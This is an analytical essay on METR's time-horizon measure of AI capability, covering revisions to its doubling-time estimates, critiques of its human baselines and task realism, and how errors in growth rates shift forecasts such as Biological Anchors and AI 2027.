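Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has one of 214 minutes on METR's newer set of tasks. That is a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings in 877 days, about one every 148 days. METR fits its line to all the record-setting models instead of just these two.

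### The doubling time falls

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR published doubling times for both versions:

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Annual growth factor (1.1) |
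|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The first row is barely a test of the new tasks, because METR reused its old estimates for the models before GPT-4. METR also describes 196 days as seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. Over five years, the horizon grows about 640-fold if it doubles every 196 days and 380-fold if it doubles every seven months.

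Much of the difference between the two versions comes from new estimates for old models. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. Calculated from those two models alone, the doubling time is 188 days with the original estimates and 148 with the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two versions don't measure quite the same thing. It wrote that progress since 2023 was 20 per cent faster on the new tasks, but the doubling time was about 20 per cent shorter, which means 26 per cent more doublings a year.

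Other evidence also points to faster growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Epoch warned that the same speedup may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to the benchmark WeirdML. It estimates a time horizon of 24 minutes for GPT-4, about seven times METR's estimate, and 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about three times METR's. But time horizons grow at nearly the same rate on both sets of tasks, doubling every 4.8 months on WeirdML (confidence interval 3.8 to 5.8) and every 131 days, or 4.3 months, on METR's.

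METR tried a similar check in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports a doubling time of under three months on SWE-bench Verified, based on estimates of how long the tasks take humans. That result is now weaker evidence because some of the benchmark's answers were in models' training data.

The size of the recent acceleration depends on the longest tasks, and METR has timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more. If its estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out this risk.

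### Claude Opus 4.6 and the end of the scale

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks used to measure the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model with a measured horizon well beyond that, and METR had to revise the estimate within two weeks.

The mistake concerned regularization, a penalty that statisticians add to a fit to discourage extreme values. METR's penalty discouraged steep curves, so every model's curve came out slightly too shallow. For a strong model with few tasks near its limit, a shallower curve crosses 50 per cent success at a longer task length, so its estimated horizon is longer. On 3 March 2026 METR removed the penalty's effect, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 per cent. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, so the first estimate, from 20 February, can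 have been no higher than about 15 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the corrected value's 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

Later that month METR examined how much other reasonable choices would change the result.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
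| Same slope β for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because better results lower the model's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by falling gradually, which keeps it above 50% for longer. Without the failures, the best fit is steeper and crosses 50% sooner, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours.

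Errors in the task lengths matter because the longest times in any noisy set are likely to be overestimates, as with the winner's curse. METR found that one person's time was usually within a factor of three of the true length. It considered its adjustment for overestimation very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent for the leading models.

Private tasks are those whose instructions and solutions METR has not published. The public tasks make up about 15 per cent of the total, and leaving them out changes most models' horizons by 5 to 10 per cent. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40 per cent, almost entirely because of a few public AI research tasks that involve making a program or model perform better. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR suspected that the drop mainly reflected how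 much a handful of tasks can change a horizon.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A reply in the discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* pointed out that the chart's wide confidence intervals come largely from uncertainty about the tasks. All the models attempt the same tasks, so one model can be clearly better than another even when their intervals overlap.

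One model's result still isn't enough to determine how fast horizons are growing. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. The newer model's expected horizon would be 6.4 hours if horizons doubled every seven months, or 9 hours if they doubled every 89 days. Both values are within the uncertainty interval for its measured horizon.

Comparing models a year apart is more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every 3.3 months over that year. With the lowest figure in the table, it doubled every five months, which is still faster than the original seven.

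The faster growth surprised Cotra, a forecaster who had recently joined METR. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be under 40. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours. By early March she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 at least once.

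### Exponential growth or an S-curve

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid with an inflection point on 6 June 2025. A simple sigmoid reaches half its maximum height at its inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of one and a half to two hours on METR's original tasks, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly three to four hours.

Ge and colleagues measured this curve's errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of the times. Using minutes gives recent models nearly all the influence on the fit. A 10 per cent error on GPT-5's 138 minutes adds about 190 to the sum of squared errors, while a 100 per cent error on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds only 29. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison was unfair because METR had not tried to minimise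 errors in minutes.

METR replies that it has seen no sign of the growth slowing, and that small differences in the data can greatly change where such a curve levels off.

Results from later models soon ruled out the simple sigmoid. Ge and colleagues' data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out the same month, had a horizon of nearly five hours. Opus 4.6 followed in February, and even the lower bound of its confidence interval is above the ceiling the sigmoid implied.

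Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model, whose forecast held up longer. It multiplies one sigmoid for an AI model's basic ability by another for its reasoning. The first sigmoid passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off unless a new breakthrough adds another sigmoid.

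The evidence since July favours METR, at least for tasks that a program can check. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This doesn't refute the idea that growth depends on a series of breakthroughs, since there may have been another one.

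The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, but this is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a new direction for research. A forecaster who extends the trend to all of AI research assumes that progress on checkable tasks will carry over to work like this.

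### Whether ten times longer means ten times harder

Equal steps on METR's chart represent equal gains in ability only if difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this using the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

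Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than METR's method did. The choice of curve matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's confidence intervals.

Part of the reason may be how people spend their time on short tasks. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time is a poor indicator of how hard the task is for a model.

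Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. They calculated an ability score for each model without converting it to minutes, and the rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore record relative ability well even where the minutes are misleading. The flat stretch can't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by then. But there could be another flat or steep stretch among longer tasks, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect it.

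Very long tasks cause another difficulty, because people usually divide them up. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra argues that most months-long software projects similarly consist of shorter tasks that different people could do in parallel. If that were completely true, a model that could handle 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, and horizons longer than that would mean little. Cotra doubts that it is completely true, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

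Horizons also vary greatly by type of work. Kwa reports that METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### Problems with the human times

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human completion times are the chart's weakest point. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and for the main group of 97 tasks in the original study it used only 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. It also paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest, but Witkin argues that an average participant would still earn more by working slowly.

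Witkin's best evidence comes from METR's own test on problems in METR's software. The engineers who maintained the software solved the problems 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired. If the same ratio applied to a 12-hour task, someone who knew the project well could finish it in 40 minutes to about two and a half hours.

METR agrees that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. It says they represent how long a new employee or a freelancer with little background knowledge would take. That is a reasonable definition, but a company would be badly wrong to read "12 hours" as a day and a half of its senior engineers' work.

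Such errors affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. If every task takes a fifth of the listed time, every horizon shrinks to a fifth and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin objects that the error is probably larger for long tasks, because expertise saves more time on them. Suppose the listed times are correct for one-minute tasks but five times too long for 10-hour ones, with the error growing steadily in between. An increase from one minute to 10 hours is 9.2 doublings, but the true increase, from one minute to two hours, is only 6.9. The true doubling time would then be a third longer, 175 days instead of 131. That would be a significant correction, but growth would still be exponential and faster than METR originally estimated.

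*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

Witkin also complained that METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times, and he expected those errors to be enormous. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals by only 14 per cent, although that figure doesn't cover a systematic error.

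Some of the errors make AI models look worse than they are. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is evidence that the task may take longer. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it had, the listed times for those tasks would be too short for an ordinary professional, and true growth could be faster than METR reports.

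Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score all of them, none requires working with other people, and few penalize a single mistake. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of attempts at the messier half of the tasks, the ones most like real work. METR had published these limitations itself, and it later found that success dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Its original paper found that the trend did not depend much on the choice of tasks.

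*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data from inside AI companies. At 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short window, and company research involves a different mix of tasks from the benchmarks. If the gap keeps widening, though, the benchmark trend will be a poor guide to how fast AI can take over research.

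### How the meaning changes in retelling

The times in METR's time horizon come from human experts, but many people take the horizon for the length of time an AI system can work by itself. An April 2026 New York Times article, republished as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, introduced the measure by saying that people wanted to know how long agents "could work before getting stuck", though it later correctly explained that the times come from human experts. On its own page, METR answers "No" to the question of whether the horizon is how long an agent can act autonomously. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might take two or three hours to finish a task that takes an expert 12. An agent can also run for days without achieving anything.

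The article also says that models complete tasks of this length "reliably", but the headline figure is for a 50 per cent success rate. For Opus 4.6, requiring an 80 per cent success rate shortens the horizon from 12 hours to about 70 minutes. Some work needs a success rate above 98 per cent before it is worth automating. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR has in total.

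Reports sometimes attach the newer growth rate to the older chart. METR's original plot showed task lengths doubling every seven months, but Newsroom America wrote that it showed them doubling every four. Over five years, doubling every four months gives about 33,000-fold growth, compared with 380-fold for doubling every seven. The mistake also hides the acceleration, because a reader would think the doubling time had been four months all along.

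Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. This omits that the doubling was in task length and that the tasks were in software. Kwa points out that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can automate, since a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways. METR's own trials show that the two are only loosely connected. In 2025 it found that software developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools. A follow-up in early 2026, by which time the horizon had grown several-fold, estimated that the tools made developers about 20 per cent faster.

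*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* claims that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year". It also projects that AI in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5, though it adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. These projections imply that GPT-5 was 25 times as capable as GPT-4. METR's original 50% horizons for the two models give almost the same ratio, 26. METR later revised its tasks, which raised the ratio for the same two models to 61 in Time Horizon 1.1.

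## How a wrong growth rate changes a forecast

Forecasters turn a time horizon into a forecast by picking a task length as a milestone and calculating when models will reach it. The date depends mostly on the doubling time. They have applied the same reasoning to training compute, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

### From a trend to a date

The inference has four premises:

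1. The time horizon has doubled every d months.
2. It will go on doubling every d months.
3. A model with a longer time horizon has more of the ability that matters.
4. The milestone corresponds to a known time horizon.

Even the past growth rate is open to dispute. METR's estimates of the doubling time for AI time horizons range from 196 days down to 89, depending on the year the data start, and choosing between them means guessing whether the recent acceleration will last. The growth is real, since horizons grew exponentially whichever year the data start and the benchmark WeirdML gives a similar rate, but forecasters still have a range of rates to choose from.

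The trend may also slow, because developers can't increase their spending on chips this fast forever. In reply, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By that rule, the trend that began in 2019 should continue until late 2034, but the faster one that began in 2024 should continue only until late 2029. Growth could also speed up, since METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours. The best models have now reached at least the lower end of that range.

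It is harder to know whether METR's tasks measure the ability that matters. A program can check the answers to most of them, but in November 2026 METR found that models still did badly at work requiring judgement. One answer is to forecast something narrower, as the AI Futures Project does. It uses the time horizon only to predict when AI will automate coding, and it models "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, separately. This approach still assumes that success on test tasks carries over to a company's own code.

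Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to automate coding. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has asked whether one month at 80 per cent success would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. The second horizon is 1,200 times as long as the first, a difference of about ten doublings. Those doublings take six years at seven months each but less than three and a half at four months each, so the choice of threshold changes the forecast less when growth is faster.

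### How far each error moves the date

If a model's horizon is h and the milestone is M, the wait is

t = d × log2(M/h)

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000.

| Milestone | Doublings needed | Wait at 7 months each | Wait at 4 months each | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work | 3.4 | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |
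| A year of work | 7.0 | 49 months | 28 months | 21 months |
| Ten years of work | 10.3 | 72 months | 41 months | 31 months |

An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings needed to reach a milestone, so the forecast is further off for more distant milestones. An error in the starting level shifts every forecast date by the same amount. If the true horizon is 8 hours instead of 16, every wait in the table lengthens by one doubling time, either seven months or four.

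*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* makes the same point with OpenAI's model o1, which came out in December 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon is about eight doublings away. At the paper's past rate of one doubling every 218 days, that would take 4.8 years, until the autumn of 2029. At METR's later estimate of one every 131 days, o1's successors would reach it in October 2027.

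Errors in the starting level have a small effect on a forecast only if the level is known fairly well. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. A forecaster who requires 80% success for the milestone must therefore add more than three doublings, which makes a one-month horizon twice as many doublings away. A wrong doubling time then causes twice as large an error in the forecast date.

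### Biological Anchors and the missing algorithmic progress

*Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would match human abilities, is the best-known example of a forecast that used too low a growth rate. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, mainly by comparison with the human brain, and then when developers would have that much. The forecast used effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms halve the operations needed for a given result, effective compute doubles on the same chips. Her central estimate was around 2050.

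*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compares Cotra's growth rates with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. She was close on how fast spending would rise and chips would get cheaper. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which she put at about 1.3x a year; Epoch's figure is 3.0x.

According to Alexander, the forecast had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude. The table shows how long that much growth takes at a constant rate. This calculation is much simpler than Cotra's model, which averaged over several guesses about the compute required.

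| Growth in effective compute | Time to grow by a factor of 10^12 |
|---|---|
| 3.6x a year, as forecast | 22 years |
| 8.3x, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 13 years |
| 10.7x, with everything corrected | 12 years |

Correcting that one number removes nine of the ten years of error.

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of image-recognition models, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. She lowered this rate because she expected faster progress on narrow, well-defined tests than towards a system with broad abilities. But later research found that efficiency improves more slowly on easy tasks, and matching AlexNet had become easy. She had therefore applied a growth rate for one quantity to another. The same kind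 of error inflates many statistics, but here it made the forecast too slow. Even without her adjustment, the wait in the simple calculation would have been 18 years.

The size of the correction's effect on the real forecast is less clear than Alexander suggests. He cites a recalculation by Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, as showing that Epoch's numbers bring the date forward to 2030. Crox made two changes to a later model by Tom Davidson, which adds the effect of AI on AI research.

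| Version of Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Growth rates corrected | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of what current AI can do | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of about 2030 is an average over faster and slower scenarios. The corrected growth rates account for only five or six years of the change in the date. Much of the rest comes from an assumption that the AI of 2024 could already automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data. This assumption cut the effective compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations. It changes a level rather than a growth rate, but a factor of 5,000 is large enough to move the date as much as the corrected growth rates do.

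*Contra Alexander's half-defence of Bio Anchors* makes the related point that estimating the compute needed was the hard part of the problem, and that Kokotajlo, who praised Cotra's model, replaced that part with his own estimates. Alexander anticipates this objection, arguing that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes her result. Crox's calculation suggests that this was partly luck. Correcting the wrong growth rates doesn't establish how much compute is needed, and no one has been able to test the corrected date yet.

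Cotra published ranges and let readers change her assumptions, but the model still gave less than a 10 per cent chance of dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, one of its early critics, thought it was overconfident because it treated core variables such as algorithmic efficiency as fixed numbers. A model that varies the compute requirement widely but fixes the growth rate will understate the uncertainty in its forecast, even if the final range is wide.

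### When each doubling gets easier

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding at leading companies in early 2027. A timelines model accompanied it. Besides ordinary exponential growth, the model allowed for growth in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

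T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

This never exceeds 10T, however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the initial doubling time. The next table compares three assumptions, each with a first doubling time of seven months.

| Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 24 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| 7 | 49 months | 37 months | 66 months |
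| 14 | 98 months | 54 months | 196 months |
| Unlimited | Never | 70 months | Never |

The assumed growth rate hardly affects the forecast date for a milestone a few doublings away. But it shifts the date by years for a milestone fourteen doublings away, such as going from a 16-hour time horizon to one of about 130 years of work.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model in June 2025. The model started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, so its accelerating curve reached infinity within 45 months. The critique pointed out that the curve would do this from any starting horizon. Another reader had changed the 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for the milestone still fell in 2026. One of the model's authors objected that the median had moved by several years, to 2035, because the model didn't always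 use the accelerating curve.

Forecasters who assume the same accelerating curve can also give similar dates even when they disagree greatly about what a milestone requires. Two of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland, set the threshold for a "superhuman coder" at 1.5 months and 10 years of work, respectively. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the second threshold is reached 28 months after the first. If each doubling is 10 per cent shorter than the last, the gap is less than eight months.

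Past data isn't enough to tell whether the assumption is right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results, and both fit about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

The AI Futures Project's main argument for acceleration is theoretical. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon should have no limit, so the trend must at some point rise faster than an exponential. But METR measures how often a model succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite even for a model that outperforms everyone. Cotra gives a more practical reason to expect acceleration. People can divide up long projects, so the time one person would need grows much faster than the real difficulty. Neither argument leads to a figure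 of 10 per cent.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the problems added up to a bad model. The modelers had already paid titotal $500. Lifland also revised the model to treat the 10 per cent as uncertain, and his median shifted later by about two years.

The group's new model of December 2025 moved the date much further. With median settings, the old version had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, or in September 2028 with plain exponential growth. The new one gave December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference. About two years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before the milestone. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, but improvements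 get harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated the speed-up. Slower expected growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and new estimates of other inputs each added about a year. The changes to the model moved the forecast more than the evidence that had come in since April.

The new model's forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, it predicted an "automated coder", a system that can replace a company's whole coding staff, in 2029. Assuming constant doubling times moved the forecast to 2034, but a constant doubling time of four months, closer to the recent trend, brought it back to 2030. Kokotajlo was unsure whether to hold everything else fixed in this comparison, because a different curve might also change which horizon he considered sufficient for an automated coder.

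By mid-2026 the group had stopped relying on time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. The group prefers to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2x, set the milestone at 20x, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Subtracting one makes the measure zero when AI is no help, but it also makes small differences in uplift important.

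| Uplift today | Basis for the estimate | Wait until 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of METR's study of developers | 44 months |
| 1.2x | High end of the same study | 33 months |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months |
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 months |

METR thinks its uplift figures are too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much they gain. The growth rate is uncertain too. The employees' surveys imply that uplift minus one doubled about every two months, but Kokotajlo's group lengthened this to 3.5 months because one model had been unusually far ahead of the trend. Switching to uplift makes the milestone easier to define, but nobody yet knows the starting level well.

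### What slower compute growth would do

All these forecasts depend on how fast developers can add compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens to the time horizon if that growth slows. They assume that the horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. A given percentage rise in effective compute always produces the same percentage rise in the horizon, so that

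growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ measures how strongly the horizon responds and growth means the continuous rate. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Ideas get harder to find, so after a while efficiency grows at a fixed multiple, k, of the growth in experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, then

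growth of Y = γ × (1 + k) × growth of compute

The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute. With their estimates of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for k, the multiplier is nearly 0.9. If compute grows 4x a year, the horizon doubles about every 6.8 months. Halving the growth rate, to 2x a year, lengthens the doubling time to 13.6 months, so going from 16 hours to a month of work takes almost four years instead of two.

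Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50 per cent success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining doublings happen after the slowdown.

The main difficulty is isolating the effect of compute, because compute, time horizons and many other things all rose steadily from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family were trained with the same algorithms. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though they levelled off slightly among the largest models. Two families are not much evidence. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer, at seven years instead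 of two for a one-week horizon.

The recent acceleration is harder to reconcile with their theory. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every four months, but Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown steadily at about 5x a year since 2020. Total research compute may have grown faster than training compute, but reasoning models probably account for much of the acceleration. Another new method could also offset slower compute growth.

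The model also assumes that only compute limits algorithmic progress, so AI systems can't speed it up by supplying more research labour. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If compute growth halved while hiring continued, horizon growth would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50. A large workforce of AI systems could make a much bigger difference.

Whitfill and colleagues also used their framework to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had underestimated. They got 3.5x a year, close to Epoch's figure, but with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2x to 37x. In the simple calculation for *Biological Anchors*, with compute growing 3.6x a year, the lower limit gives a wait of 14 years and the upper limit gives less than six.

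### Forecasts that were too low and too high

Cotra's more recent forecasts have also mostly been too low. In January 2026, she forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. She also predicted a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index for the end of 2026, but the record reached 174 in November.

Cotra predicted that AI companies' annualised revenue would rise from $4.5 billion to $17 billion in 2025, but it reached about $30.5 billion. Her starting figure may have been too low, since someone who looked into it put revenue at the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion. Applying her growth factor to that figure gives about $24 billion, so a low baseline could explain around half of the miss. By contrast, her benchmark predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high.

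In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored ten other predictions after seven months. She had given each of five tasks an 80 per cent chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year, and each of five harder tasks a 20 per cent chance. By 13 August AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, both on the easier list. They had also solved more than a dozen open mathematical questions. She thought this met one of her harder predictions in spirit, though AI had perhaps not yet written a publishable paper. But no AI had come close to organising a wedding, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

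*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Its authors compared the scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026), and have kept updating the comparison. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the actual pace of progress at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's, and the later update put it at 70 to 90 per cent. Between the two estimates, the authors dropped some old predictions from the comparison, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. One of the largest gaps between the scenario and events was in how much AI speeds up AI research, partly because the authors now think they overestimated that effect at the scenario's starting point. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and saw no sign that it had.

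The same group then overcorrected. Its December 2025 model predicted dates several years later than before, but coding agents improved faster than expected over the following months, and in early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Older forecasts are harder to judge because people tend to remember the ones that still look good. The AI Futures Project credits compute-based forecasting with a "surprisingly good track record", citing Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg predicted in about 2000 that it would arrive in the late 2020s, and it is too early to score those forecasts. In Crox's most aggressive scenario, AI would automate the whole economy in 2026, which has not happened.

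In this sample, forecasts of things people measure directly, such as test scores and revenue, were more often too low, while forecasts that relied on AI speeding up its own development were more often too high. Cotra's benchmark predictions for 2025 are an exception. The sample can't establish a general rule because it includes only a few forecasters, who read one another's work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whether anyone's probabilities are reliable.

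### Counting the same evidence several times

A forecaster naturally becomes more confident when several methods give the same date. In mid-2026 Kokotajlo was "struck" that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue had "independently" led to nearly the same forecast for the automated coder, and he took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

However, the three methods share a large part of the calculation. Each one estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need, and the model converts all three amounts into dates using the same projection of effective compute. Suppose the estimates are 100, 150 and 200 times today's level. If effective compute grows 10x a year, the waits are 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 years. If it grows only 4x a year, they are 3.3, 3.6 and 3.8 years. The dates are close together in both cases, so their agreement can't show which growth rate is right.

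The inputs also overlap. Kokotajlo's evidence for the growth of uplift came largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the revenue trend was largely Anthropic's, and Anthropic's models had set several recent time-horizon records. An unusually good year at Anthropic would have raised all three trends. The same person also guessed the parameters for each method. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but acknowledged that it might still have been biased towards its existing views.

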